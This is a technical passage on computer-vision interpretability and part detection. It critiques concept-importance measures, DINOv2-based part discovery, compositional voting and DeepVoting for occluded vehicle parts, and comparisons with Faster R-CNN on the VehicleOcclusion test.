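The numerator is the average variation that remains when the strengths of all other concepts are held fixed. In the example, this gives 0.8 for the wheel, 0.2 for the tarmac and 0 for the door panel. Unlike the small step, it captures interactions between concepts, but it does not show that tarmac counts against a car.

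To check these rankings, Fel and colleagues removed concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. They also did the reverse, adding concepts to an empty code. In ResNet-50, the rankings became more accurate towards the end of the network. Fel and colleagues proved that several simple methods give the best possible ranking at the last hidden layer, because the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

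That proof does not apply to pool-4, because three convolutional and three fully connected layers follow it. The effect of removing a wheel may depend on whether those layers also receive activations for a headlight or a windscreen.

Removing a visual concept cleanly is difficult too. One could subtract each feature vector's component along the cluster centre. But pool-4 values are never negative, so all cluster centres point in broadly similar directions, and the subtraction also changes vectors for other parts. In the example with two filters, subtracting the wheel direction (0.8, 0.6) from the headlight vector (0.9, 0.1) in this way leaves (0.28, −0.37). The headlight vector loses about half its length and gains a negative value, which the network would never produce. A drop in the score for "car" could then come from the change to the headlight vectors or from the unnatural input, rather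 than from the loss of the wheels. It would help to remove other cluster centres in the same way and compare the result with pictures in which something covers the wheels.

Patterns in a network's earlier layers can also contain useful information that its final features do not fully capture. *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, by Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, used matrix factorisation to find salient regions in VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, and then clustered the activations of those regions across several layers. The clusters included car wheels, legs and hats. In a collection of 196 car models, they also included headlight and grille shapes. Adding a count of these clusters to the network's final features reduced classification errors by 42.5% on average.

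More recently, Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries with the classifier by finding, for each class, the pattern most similar to that class's weights in the network's last layer. With 32,000 patterns, the average similarity in ResNet-50 was 0.31 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.62 for the stable version. Similarity matters because a pattern at right angles to all class weights has no direct effect on the scores. It is weaker evidence than removal, however, since a pattern can be similar to a class's weights but rarely active.

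The place where a concept fires can also be misleading. In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's features and calculated which patterns contributed most to each class. For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three patterns fired almost everywhere except on the animal. It looked like a background detector, but it vanished when they masked the animal. This is possible because every feature vector in DINOv2 can depend on the whole picture. A pool-4 vector depends only on a small patch, so a pool-4 concept cannot respond to an animal outside that patch.

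### Clusters from self-supervised transformers

DINO and its successors are vision transformers, which divide a picture into squares and repeatedly mix information between them while computing a vector for each. They are trained to give similar outputs for differently cropped or altered copies of the same picture. A common version of DINOv2 divides a 224×224-pixel picture into a 16×16 grid of 14×14-pixel squares and computes 768 numbers for each square. This grid is about as fine as pool-4's.

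The simplest way to find parts is nearly the same as for visual concepts, which is to separate the object from the background, pool the vectors from many pictures and run K-means. Because each vector can reflect the whole picture, a cluster might distinguish a left wing from a right one, which is hard to do from a small patch. But a cluster might also depend only on position. Fel and colleagues found three patterns in DINOv2 that were active across the entire dataset and encoded whether a square lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom. If all the objects face the same way, a cluster based on position could look like a cluster for a part.

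Another weakness is that a single square can contain more than one part, which Rawlekar and Gupta found in 22% of the squares on the object. Their method, Part-DINO, therefore uses changes in contrast to divide each picture into about 500 small regions, averages the DINOv2 features within each region, and clusters these averages. With four clusters on pictures of birds, this raised the agreement with the true parts from 0.33 to 0.54 on one of the measures described below. The method adds only 72 milliseconds per picture, but it depends on visible edges, so shadows can create false borders and parts of the same colour can merge.

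*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps DINOv2 fixed but trains a second network on top of it, also without labels. The method hides 90% of the picture and fills each gap with one of a few learned part descriptions, and the network has to restore the missing content from them. This encourages each description to cover a region with a consistent appearance.

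These studies use four sets of pictures: CUB (birds), CelebA (faces) and two versions of PartImageNet, a collection from Yuille's group with part outlines for 109 or 158 categories. They report two main measures of agreement between the clusters and the annotated parts:

NMI = 2 I / (H₁ + H₂)

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

Normalised mutual information (NMI) compares the information I that clusters and parts share with the entropy H of each, which measures how finely it divides the picture. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of pixels. S is the number of pairs that both the clustering and the annotators group together, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average of the number the clustering groups together and the number the annotators do. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, and neither requires the clusters to have names.

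The table gives NMI and then ARI, in per cent, for 16 clusters on birds and faces and 50 on PartImageNet. The last column shows the best method trained with labels for whole images, such as a bird's species.

| Pictures | K-means on DINOv2 squares, object mask given | Part-DINO, no training | Trained without labels | Trained with image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 57 / 35 | 65 / 46 | 79 / 67 | 73 / 56 |
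| Faces | 2 / 0 | 41 / 25 | 70 / 60 | 77 / 71 |
| PartImageNet, 109 categories | 40 / 60 | 30 / 65 | 54 / 74 | 46 / 62 |
| PartImageNet, 158 categories | 32 / 65 | 42 / 67 | 55 / 74 | 44 / 60 |

Plain K-means finds a lot of part structure in birds, but training a second network improves the result considerably. On three of the four sets, the method that uses no labels outperforms the methods that use image labels.

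Plain K-means scores close to zero on faces, but this could reflect a mismatch in scale between clusters and labels, as with the keypoints on cars. CelebA provides only five points for scoring, near the eyes, nose and mouth. If the clusters separate face, hair and neck, all five points may fall into the same cluster, giving a score near zero even though the clusters are sensible.

### What the part-discovery scores leave out

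A high score on PartImageNet does not necessarily mean that a method finds parts. For example, a picture of twelve pixels might have six of background, three of a bird's head and three of its wing. A method that finds only the bird's outline, without separating the head from the wing, puts 15 + 15 = 30 pairs of pixels in the same group. The annotators put 15 + 3 + 3 = 21 pairs in the same group, and all of these are among the 30. The number of shared pairs expected by chance is 21 × 30 / 66 = 9.5, so the ARI is (21 − 9.5) / (25.5 − 9.5) = 0.72, which is high. The NMI is also high, at 0.80.

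Published results suggest that this happens in practice. When Xia and colleagues removed the component of their training that keeps different parts distinct, the network grouped dissimilar regions together and sometimes found only the whole object. Yet the NMI rose from 34% to 56% and the ARI from 65% to 77% with eight clusters on the larger version of PartImageNet.

The object mask has a similar effect. On the smaller version, also with eight clusters, K-means on DINOv2 features had an ARI of 8% with its original way of finding the object, and 55% when Rawlekar and Gupta used masks from SAM 3, a separate segmentation network. Dividing the object into regions raised the ARI only to 63% and lowered the NMI from 33% to 30%. Most of the ARI thus appears to come from separating the object from its background. Scoring only the pixels on the object would remove this advantage.

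These figures can't be compared with the AP of visual concepts, because AP measures how well one selected cluster detects one part, while NMI and ARI measure how well all the clusters together divide the picture. To compare the networks, one could run the vehicle test on DINOv2 features with the same crops, number of clusters and 56-pixel rule.

### The gap to supervised segmentation

The comparisons by Xia and colleagues and by Rawlekar and Gupta include no network trained on part outlines, so they do not measure how much clustering loses compared with full supervision. The gap between their scores and 100% does not measure this loss either, because a fixed number of clusters rarely matches the annotated parts one for one, and even a supervised network makes mistakes.

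One could measure the gap by training a linear classifier to predict the parts from the same DINOv2 vectors and scoring it with NMI and ARI on the same pixels. If it did much better than K-means, the vectors would contain the part information without grouping by part, as the support vector machine results suggested for pool-4. If it did only slightly better, the network would be the limiting factor.

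A single labelled picture makes clustering more useful. *INSID3* (2026) uses the features of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, to find whatever someone has outlined in an example picture when it appears in a new one. It first selects the best-matching cluster, which often covers only a distinctive part, such as a person's head or a giraffe's neck, and then adds regions with similar features. Across nine tests on whole objects, parts and particular individuals, its predicted regions had a mean IoU of 55%, compared with 47% for another method that combined DINOv3 with a network trained on outlined objects.

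Newer features also have fewer faults. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2 does well on other tasks but fails to find whole objects without labels, partly because of artefacts in its feature grid. DINOv3 corrects much of this and outperforms both earlier versions. This should also help with finding parts, although dividing an object into parts is a different task from finding the object.

But better features are not always easier to understand. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues showed people where a pattern fires in nine pictures and had them click where it would fire in a new one. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, patterns from a transformer trained with object names scored 86, those from DINOv2 scored 71, and those from DINOv3 scored 80. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's patterns. For clusters from these networks, a row of convincing example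 patches is therefore even weaker evidence than it was for VGG-16.

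## Combining visual concepts to locate a hidden part

A part usually has several visual concepts, and each tends to fire at a consistent distance from the part's centre. In *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects*, Wang and colleagues used both facts to build a detector that combines 45 concepts for each part. If a bush covers a car's wheel, the detector can still locate it from the concepts for the door and the bumper.

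The detector is trained only on uncovered objects, although it is meant for partly covered ones. No training set can include every way of covering an object, so Wang and colleagues expect a network trained on covered objects to overfit to the patterns of covering it has seen.

K-means finds the concepts without part labels, but the stage that combines them into part detectors is supervised. For each pair of concept and part, the method uses the labeled parts to learn a map of offsets, a firing threshold and a scoring function. The 39 car parts, with 45 concepts each, require 1,755 such sets.

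### Where the part lies relative to the concept

Training uses objects cropped and scaled as they were for the clustering. The method searches all grid positions within 120 pixels of each marked part for the one whose feature vector is closest to the concept's centre. The offset is the step from that position to the part. For example, if a concept responds to the upper edge of a wheel, 48 pixels above the wheel's centre, the offset is usually three grid positions down.

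Offsets range from −7 to 7 positions in each direction, which gives a 15×15 map with 225 cells. The frequency Fr(Δp) is the share of marked parts with the offset Δp, and the method keeps only the cells with an above-average frequency. A concept that is useful for locating the part has a few cells with high frequencies. A concept unrelated to the part still has a closest match somewhere within 120 pixels, but the location of that match varies from picture to picture, so the map is scattered. (*Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* prints the offset with the opposite sign. Anyone who used that version with the voting formula below would place each part on the wrong side of its concept.)

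A distance of 120 pixels is more than half the height of a 224-pixel crop. Each feature vector also depends on a patch that extends 50 pixels from its centre, so content up to 170 pixels away can help locate a part.

### How much a match is worth

The same distance to a cluster centre can mean different things for different concepts. A concept for painted metal may have a close match almost anywhere on a car, while a concept for headlights may have one only near headlights. The method therefore collects two histograms for each pair of concept and part. F⁺(r) describes how often the best match around a marked part has the distance r, and F⁻(r) describes the same for places far from any such part. The evidence from a match is the log-likelihood ratio:

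Λ(r) = ln [(F⁺(r) + ε) / (F⁻(r) + ε)]

For example, if 15% of the marked parts but only 2% of the other places have their best match at a certain distance, then Λ = ln 7.5 ≈ 2.0. The constant ε = 10⁻⁷ prevents division by zero where a histogram is empty, but Λ can still take extreme values. A distance that occurs for 5% of the marked parts and none of the other places gets a Λ of about 13, which may only reflect a small sample.

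Each concept's firing threshold is the distance within which it has a match for 95% of the marked parts. This loose threshold lets in many false matches, which Wang and colleagues expect the later steps to filter out. The method then selects the 45 concepts that fire least often where the part is absent. Since each fires near 95% of the marked parts, on average about 43 of the 45 fire near a part in the training pictures, so many can fail to fire and still leave others to indicate the part.

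### Adding up the votes

On a new picture, the method searches for one part at a time. Wherever one of the 45 concepts fires, it adds a number, called a vote, to each position that the offset map allows:

vote = 0.3 · Λ(r) + 0.7 · ln(Fr(Δp)/U)

Here U is the average frequency in the offset map. The first term depends on how well the concept matches, and the second on how common the offset is. If the two were independent pieces of evidence, they should have equal weight under probability theory. Wang and colleagues set the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 and give no results for other values.

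When one concept fires at several positions and their votes reach the same place, only the highest vote counts, so a wheel that activates four neighbouring positions doesn't count four times. But votes from different concepts that respond to the same wheel still add up as if they were independent, so the total overstates the evidence.

Finally, the method sets negative votes to zero, which is known as clipping, and adds up the rest:

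score(p) = Σ max(0, vote), summed over the 45 concepts

The following example uses three concepts and invented numbers. The target is a car's side window, and a bush hides the wheel below it.

| Concept | Λ | Fr/U | Vote | Vote after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window frame | 2.0 | 3 | 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Door | 1.5 | 2 | 0.45 + 0.49 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wheel | −4.0 | 1 | −1.2 + 0 = −1.20 | 0 |
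| Total | | | 1.10 | 2.30 |

Clipping keeps the score at 2.30 when the wheel is hidden. Without clipping or a firing threshold, the score would fall to 1.10. In practice, such a poor match would usually lie beyond the threshold, so the wheel concept would cast no vote. Both clipping and the threshold therefore prevent a missing concept from changing the score.

Clipping doesn't remove all the negative evidence, because it comes after the two terms are added. With Fr/U = 3, a match with Λ = −2 gives a vote of −0.6 + 0.77 = 0.17. This raises the score, even though such a match is about seven times as likely where the part is absent as where it is present.

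Each peak in the resulting map is a detection with a 100×100-pixel box. When the size of the object is known, voting reaches an mAP of 59.8% at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 30.6% for the best single concepts.

When the size is unknown, the method tries ten sizes of the picture, with the shorter side ranging from 224 to 976 pixels. As with single concepts, it finds the best size for each part, averages these sizes over all parts, and runs the vote again at the average. The estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.19, compared with 1.35 for single concepts, and the mAP falls to 53.1%. The average includes parts hidden from the camera, such as the rear lights of a car seen from the front, and their best sizes are largely arbitrary. The largest version of the picture also has about 19 times as many grid positions as the smallest, so a high score by accident is more likely there.

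### When a missing wheel should count

Wang and colleagues justify clipping with the proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A visible wheel should help the detector find the window, but a missing wheel should not stop it from doing so, because something may be covering the wheel.

A concept's failure to fire is generally evidence that the part is absent. Suppose a concept fires near 95% of visible windows and at 20% of visible places without a window. If it doesn't fire, a window is less likely, and how much less depends on the chance that something covers the region the concept responds to. The table gives the log-likelihood ratios, assuming that the concept never fires on a covered region and that covering is equally likely with and without a window.

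| Chance that the region is covered | Concept fires | Concept does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.56 | −2.77 |
| 30% | 1.56 | −0.94 |
| 70% | 1.56 | −0.27 |

As occlusion becomes more common, a missing concept quickly becomes weaker evidence, while a concept that fires remains equally strong evidence. This supports treating the two differently. Ignoring a missing concept is nearly right if the region is usually covered, but on a fully visible object it discards the stronger of the two pieces of evidence.

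Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, describes a similar position called the Probabilistic View, which holds that absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence when one would strongly expect to find evidence. Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on absence of evidence even though they seldom expect to find any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. For the missing wheel, the related hypothesis is that something covers it. The voting method does not check this, though a later model from Yuille's group represents occluders explicitly.

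Clipping also prevents the detector from counting one occluder many times. Suppose all 45 concepts for the window have the values in the first row of the table, and a bush covers the regions of 20 of them. Without clipping, the 20 absences would count as independent evidence and subtract about 55 from the score, while the other 25 concepts could add at most 39. A detector that required a positive total would then reject the window.

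Clipping can cause false alarms. The window in the worked example scores 2.30 with clipping and 1.10 if the missing wheel counts against it. At another place, three concepts might each contribute a vote of 0.6, for a total of 1.8. Clipping ranks the window above this place, while counting the missing wheel ranks it below. Clipping gives the right order if the window belongs to a car whose wheel is behind a bush. But if it is a shop window above an empty pavement and the other place is a real car window, clipping ranks the false alarm above the true detection. The voting method cannot distinguish these two cases because the wheel concept fails to fire in both.

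The effect on AP may be smaller than the example suggests, since AP depends only on how the detections rank. If all 45 concepts had the same values, clipping would not change the ranking, because both scores would depend only on how many concepts fire. Clipping can change the ranking when the concepts differ. For example, one concept might fire at 5% of places without the part and another at 50%, while both fire near 95% of the parts. If absences count, the difference in score between firing and not firing is 5.89 for the first concept and 2.94 for the second, so the first is twice as large. With clipping, the differences are 2.94 and 0.64, so the first is almost five times as large. Clipping therefore makes the ranking depend more on the concepts that rarely fire by mistake. As occlusion becomes more likely, the best weights get closer to those that clipping gives.

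A detector that accepts low scores to find heavily covered objects also produces more false alarms. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a later model from the same group. When the threshold is low enough to find a heavily covered car, the model can also mistake an empty patch of sky for an aeroplane, because it has learned to associate aeroplanes with blue backgrounds.

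Clipping also does not help when an occluder looks like a part, because the occluder then adds positive votes. The group's test pictures understate this problem because none of the occluders are vehicles. On a real street, the object in front of a car is often another car, whose wheels and windows would add votes for parts in the wrong places.

Wang and colleagues report no results without clipping, so there are no published figures for how much it helps under occlusion or hurts on complete objects. One could measure both effects by multiplying the negative votes by a factor between 0 and 1 and comparing the mAP at each level of occlusion. This would also require dropping the firing threshold, which otherwise removes most of the negative votes before they are scaled.

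### How many concepts, and from how far away

Wang and colleagues varied the number of concepts and the size of the neighbourhood. The standard settings of 45 concepts and 120 pixels gave an mAP of 59.8%, and the table shows the change from that score.

| Setting | Change in mAP (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 60 concepts | +0.4 |
| 30 concepts | −1.0 |
| 20 concepts | −3.3 |
| 10 concepts | −7.8 |
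| Neighbourhood of 56 pixels, 7×7 map | −4.5 |

With only ten concepts, voting has an mAP of 52.0%, far above that of the best single concept. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few concepts and from the offset maps, which correct for concepts that regularly fire away from a part's centre.

These tests used complete objects of known size, so they are weak evidence for the main reason to use 45 concepts and a larger neighbourhood, which is that some concepts remain visible when others are covered. Wang and colleagues report similar effects under occlusion but give no figures. The loss of 4.5 points with a smaller neighbourhood shows that distant concepts help even when nothing is hidden, perhaps because they distinguish parts that look alike. For instance, a wheel below and to one side could help to tell a side window from a windscreen.

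### DeepVoting: the same steps as trainable layers

The hand-built method has many separate settings, and its visual concepts are not tuned for the voting step. In *Deep Voting*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2017) replaced the method's steps with two convolutional layers, trained together, on top of pool-4. The network, DeepVoting, still learns only from complete objects.

| Hand-built voting | DeepVoting |
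|---|---|
| Distance to each cluster centre | 1×1 convolution with 256 filters |
| Firing threshold | ReLU, which sets negative values to zero |
| No equivalent | Dropout during training |
| Offset maps and weighted votes | 15×15 convolution |
| Trial of ten sizes | Separate network that predicts the size |
| Fixed box of 100×100 pixels | Same box, with a learned shift and rescaling |

A 1×1 convolution computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers at each grid position, so each of its filters can act as a visual concept, as the vc-neurons do. The ReLU then removes weak matches, but only if the layer has learned negative weights or a constant to subtract. If the weights were the cluster centres themselves, the ReLU would remove nothing, because neither the centres nor the pool-4 vectors contain negative values.

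Dropout sets a random half of the concept responses to zero at each training step, so the network learns to find parts from incomplete evidence. Real occlusion is harsher because an obstacle such as a bush removes all the responses in one area, which random selection seldom does. Zhang and colleagues say dropout improves accuracy under occlusion but don't report results without it.

The voting layer has a 15×15 grid of weights for each pair of concept and part, or about 2.2 million weights for 256 concepts and 39 car parts. A positive weight means that the concept at that offset is evidence for the part. Some learned weights are negative, so a concept that fires in the wrong place can lower a part's score, which the hand-built method does not allow.

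The ReLU is meant to keep missing concepts from counting against a part, but it doesn't fully prevent this. If training gives a concept a larger positive weight, places without that concept fall further behind in the ranking. A concept's absence can even count as positive evidence. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves that a neuron can respond more strongly when a concept is absent if it has negative weights for that concept and some other source of positive input, and DeepVoting's last layer can have both.

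To train the network, Zhang and colleagues mark the grid position closest to each part's centre with a 1, set all other positions to 0, and blur the result slightly. They then compare this label map l with the output z for the part, using the Dice coefficient:

D = 2 Σ z·l / Σ (z² + l²)

The sums run over all grid positions, and the loss is 1 minus the average of D over all parts. With the Dice coefficient, the network can't get a low loss by predicting "no part" everywhere. On a 21×14 grid with one marked position and no blur, that prediction is right at 293 of 294 positions, but D is 0, the worst possible value. An output of 1 at the marked position and three others gives D = 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4, and a perfect output gives D = 1.

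The loss doesn't train the network to reduce false detections of a part in a picture that doesn't show that part. In such a picture, l is 0 everywhere, so D is 0 for any output that contains a positive value. This follows from the formula as printed, which sums over a single picture. Summing over several pictures at once would avoid the problem.

Zhang and colleagues train DeepVoting's concepts from scratch, using only part labels, instead of clustering activations. The patches that activate each concept most still look alike and often show something recognisable, such as a windscreen. But this is no longer evidence that the activations group by part on their own, because the concepts are trained to help find parts.

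The trained concepts are hardly better than clusters when used alone as part detectors. On complete objects, with the size predicted by the separate network, the mAP is 30.4% for trained concepts and 28.0% for clusters. The trained concepts do better on cars (36.5% against 25.2%) and aeroplanes, but worse on bicycles (52.3% against 58.0%) and motorbikes. Training optimises the concepts to vote well together, so a concept can be useful even if it detects no part well alone. The full network is much more accurate than hand-built voting at every level of occlusion.

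Part of this improvement comes from better size estimates. The separate network predicts the object's size to within 10% in more than three quarters of the pictures. Providing the true size would raise DeepVoting's mAP by only 2.5 points, from 72.0% to 74.5%, compared with 6.7 points for hand-built voting.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the reach of the votes under the heaviest occlusion, with 60–80% of the object covered. The mAP was 30.6% with 11×11 weights, 31.6% with 15×15 and 31.8% with 19×19. Distant concepts help to find parts on heavily covered objects, but extending the reach from 80 to 112 pixels (11×11 to 15×15) adds only one point. Extending it in the hand-built method added 4.5 points, although that test started from a reach of only 56 pixels.

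Later detectors apply the same principle to whole objects. *HoughNet* (2021) predicts how strongly each position supports the presence of each object class in several surrounding regions, near and far. It adds these values to a map for each class, where peaks mark the objects.

Because the score is a sum, one can list the concepts that contributed most to a detection and see where they fired. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a bird completely covers a car's licence plate. DeepVoting still locates the plate, mainly because a concept for the windscreen fires above it. Here DeepVoting is predicting where a licence plate normally is. If the car had no plate behind the bird, the visible evidence and the score would be the same.

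## Comparing voting with discriminative detectors under occlusion

Scoring a detector on hidden parts requires knowing where those parts are, which a photograph of a car behind a bush does not show. Yuille's group therefore made occluded pictures by pasting other objects onto images of vehicles whose parts annotators had already marked. They used this test set, VehicleOcclusion, to compare voting with discriminative detectors, which learn only to tell labels apart and do not model how an object's features arise.

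### The VehicleOcclusion test

The group started with the 4,507 test pictures of VehicleSemanticPart. They took non-vehicle objects that annotators had outlined for the PASCAL contest and placed them at random positions on the target as occluders. To calculate how much of each vehicle was covered, they got its outline from the 3D models in PASCAL3D+.

| Level | Pasted objects | Share of the vehicle covered |
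|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | 0% |
| L1 | two | 20–40% |
| L2 | three | 40–60% |
| L3 | four | 60–80% |

(The text of *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* speaks of one to three occluders, but its tables and sample pictures have two to four.)

The same paper labels its sample pictures for these three combinations 1, 5 and 9. This suggests that the group made all nine combinations of number of occluders and coverage, but published scores only for these three. Since the number and coverage rise together, the scores can't separate their effects. The number could matter even when coverage is the same, because four small occluders have more outline than one large occluder of the same total area and so disturb more feature vectors at their edges.

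The occlusion levels apply to the whole vehicle. In an L1 picture, one wheel may be completely hidden while the rest of the vehicle is visible, so the score at each level averages over visible, partly hidden and fully hidden parts.

All the detectors were trained only on unoccluded vehicles, and none was given the object's size at test time. A detection again counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5.

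### How Faster R-CNN finds a part

The main method compared with voting was Faster R-CNN, a general object detector that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). Its two stages share the convolutional layers of a network such as VGG-16. The first proposes boxes that might contain an object, and the second classifies the contents of each box.

The first stage slides a 3×3 window over the last convolutional feature map. At each position, it considers nine boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical map has about 2,400 positions and therefore about 21,600 anchors. For each anchor, the network computes an objectness score, which rates whether the box contains any object at all, and four numbers that adjust the box. Two of them set its horizontal position and width:

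tₓ = (x − xₐ)/wₐ and t_w = ln(w/wₐ)

Here x and w are the centre and width of the adjusted box, and xₐ and wₐ are those of the anchor. If an anchor is 128 pixels wide and centred at 200, the values tₓ = 0.25 and t_w = −0.25 give a box about 100 pixels wide and centred at 232.

During training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. It counts as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3, and the anchors in between don't contribute to training. In Ren and colleagues' tests, 300 proposals per picture were enough for high accuracy.

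The second stage is the detector from *Fast R-CNN* (2015). It pools the features inside each proposed box, assigns the box to a class and adjusts its edges again. Yuille's group trained one network per vehicle class and treated each part as a separate class, so the car network classifies each box as one of 39 parts or as "background".

Wang and colleagues expected occlusion to harm both stages. If a table stands in front of a wheel, the first stage might propose no box there, and the second might fail to recognise the wheel even in a perfect box. The background class probably makes the second problem worse. A box filled mostly by a table looks more like the background examples from training than like any part, and raising the background probability lowers the wheel's. In the voting method, a table usually just adds no votes.

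### Three sets of scores for Faster R-CNN

The group published different scores for Faster R-CNN in each of three papers. The table gives the mAP in per cent, and its last column is the score at L3 divided by the score at L0. DeepVoting+ is DeepVoting trained on full pictures instead of cropped objects.

| Detector | Published in | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* | 25.9 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 25% |
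| Voting | all three papers | 53.1 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 20.1 | 38% |
| Faster R-CNN | *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* | 58.0 | 37.6 | 28.2 | 19.2 | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN | *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* | 55.5 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 32% |
| Faster R-CNN, full pictures | *Deep Voting* | 73.6 | 48.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 31% |
| DeepVoting | *Deep Voting* | 72.0 | 53.7 | 42.6 | 31.6 | 44% |
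| DeepVoting+ | *Deep Voting* | 74.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 35.2 | 48% |

In the first comparison, the group trained both Faster R-CNN and voting on cropped objects, and combined Faster R-CNN's detections from five sizes of each test image. Voting scored 4.9 points lower on unoccluded vehicles and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 points higher at the three levels of occlusion. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* repeats the voting scores but, without explanation, lists lower scores for Faster R-CNN, which increase voting's lead under occlusion to between 2.1 and 3.0 points.

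The two sets of Faster R-CNN scores differ by 1.2 to 2.6 points under occlusion, while voting led by less than one point in the first comparison. That lead is therefore little evidence that voting works better under occlusion. The two methods were about equally accurate on occluded vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Faster R-CNN on full pictures, so it could learn from the surroundings and from parts of many sizes. Its score on uncovered vehicles was 15.6 points higher than in the first comparison, and it outperformed voting at every level of occlusion, by 10.3, 6.4 and 2.9 points. The claim in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* that voting beats the deep network at all levels holds only for the weaker versions of that network.

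DeepVoting does better, trailing the stronger Faster R-CNN by 1.6 points on uncovered vehicles but leading it by 5.4, 7.6 and 8.6 points under occlusion. It also runs 2.5 times as fast and has about a tenth as many parameters. But DeepVoting is also trained discriminatively, since both its added layers learn from part labels. Its lead supports the design, which scores each part by adding up evidence from a wide area, but provides little evidence about whether the building blocks should come from clustering.

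At L3, all three versions of Faster R-CNN keep 31% to 33% of their accuracy on uncovered vehicles, which ranges from 55.5 to 73.6. This suggests that the share kept depends more on how the detector works than on how well it was trained. Voting keeps 38%, but its accuracy on uncovered vehicles is lower than that of the stronger Faster R-CNN, which would still have been the better choice for finding parts on heavily covered vehicles.

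### Where each lead comes from

The averages hide large differences between classes. The table shows, in percentage points, voting's lead over the Faster R-CNN trained on cropped objects and DeepVoting's lead over the one trained on full pictures.

| Class | Voting, L1 | Voting, L2 | Voting, L3 | DeepVoting, L1 | DeepVoting, L2 | DeepVoting, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | −3.6 | −1.2 | −0.7 | +5.2 | +4.4 | +5.8 |
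| Bicycles | +6.0 | +12.1 | +16.6 | +6.5 | +16.7 | +21.9 |
| Buses | −10.0 | −13.2 | −11.9 | +1.4 | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| Cars | 0.0 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +7.3 | +9.1 | +7.5 |
| Motorbikes | +8.2 | +5.9 | +5.0 | +9.5 | +9.0 | +9.3 |
| Trains | +1.7 | −2.7 | −3.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.4 |

Voting's lead comes from bicycles and motorbikes. Without bicycles, Faster R-CNN has the higher mean at every level, by 0.7, 1.9 and 2.3 points. Single visual concepts also detect the parts of bicycles better than those of any other class, so a few visible concepts may be enough to locate a part. Voting still beats the stronger Faster R-CNN on motorbikes at all three levels, and on bicycles at L2 and L3.

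Buses show the opposite pattern. Voting scores 58.1% on uncovered buses, 31.3% at L1 and 9.5% at L3, so it keeps 16% of its accuracy at L3, while the Faster R-CNN trained on crops keeps 33%. Errors in estimating the object's size may be a cause. Voting estimates the size from the parts, and an occluder removes some of the evidence for the right size and may add evidence for a wrong one. The estimate works well on uncovered buses, where knowing the true size would raise the score only to 60.3%. The group published no scores for occluded vehicles of known size, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from wrong sizes and how much from missing votes.

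DeepVoting leads in every class at every occlusion level. Excluding bicycles reduces its lead at L3 from 8.6 to 6.0 points, so the lead doesn't depend on that class alone.

### Missing boxes or wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues tested which stage of Faster R-CNN fails. They measured how many true parts had a proposed box, then added the true boxes to the proposals and reran the second stage. If missing boxes were the main problem, the mAP should have recovered.

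| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with a proposed box (%) | 99.3 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| mAP with the network's own proposals | 73.6 | 48.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| mAP with the true boxes added | – | 49.2 | 36.1 | 24.2 |

Even on heavily covered vehicles, the first stage misses only 7.3% of the parts. Adding the true boxes raises the mAP at L3 by 1.2 points, a tenth of the gap to DeepVoting+. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both stages perform worse under occlusion, but by these figures the classifier is by far the larger problem.

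Trains have the steepest fall in proposals, from 98.3% to 85.6%, yet adding the true boxes raises their mAP at L3 only from 10.9% to 11.3%. For cars, adding the true boxes slightly lowers the score at each level, for example from 19.8% to 19.4% at L3. The score can fall because the classifier tests every added box for all 39 parts, so a box around a headlight becomes a new error if the classifier labels it a licence plate.

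The experiment doesn't show why the classifier fails. It may overlook parts that are still partly visible, or it may mistake pieces of the occluders for parts. When a wheel is completely covered, the true box contains only the occluder, so a classifier that relies mainly on the contents of the box has little evidence that the wheel is there. Sorting the errors into these three kinds would show whether the classifier needs better features or just more context from around the box.

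### Credit for parts that nobody can see

Both voting methods can locate an entirely hidden part, as DeepVoting did with the licence plate behind the bird, and the group counts this as a strength. A detector that detects only visible parts would miss the plate and score lower.

The scores at L3 suggest that credit for finding covered parts matters. If the pasted objects cover part centres about as often as they cover the rest of the vehicle, 20% to 40% of the centres remain visible. A detector that found every part with a visible centre and nothing else would have an AP of at most 40%. On bicycles, Faster R-CNN reaches 41.1%, voting 54.3% and DeepVoting 63.0%. DeepVoting must therefore find many parts whose centres are covered, unless the occluders tend to miss the areas where bicycle parts are concentrated. Some of these parts will still be partly visible, but the published scores don't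 separate them from parts that are completely hidden.

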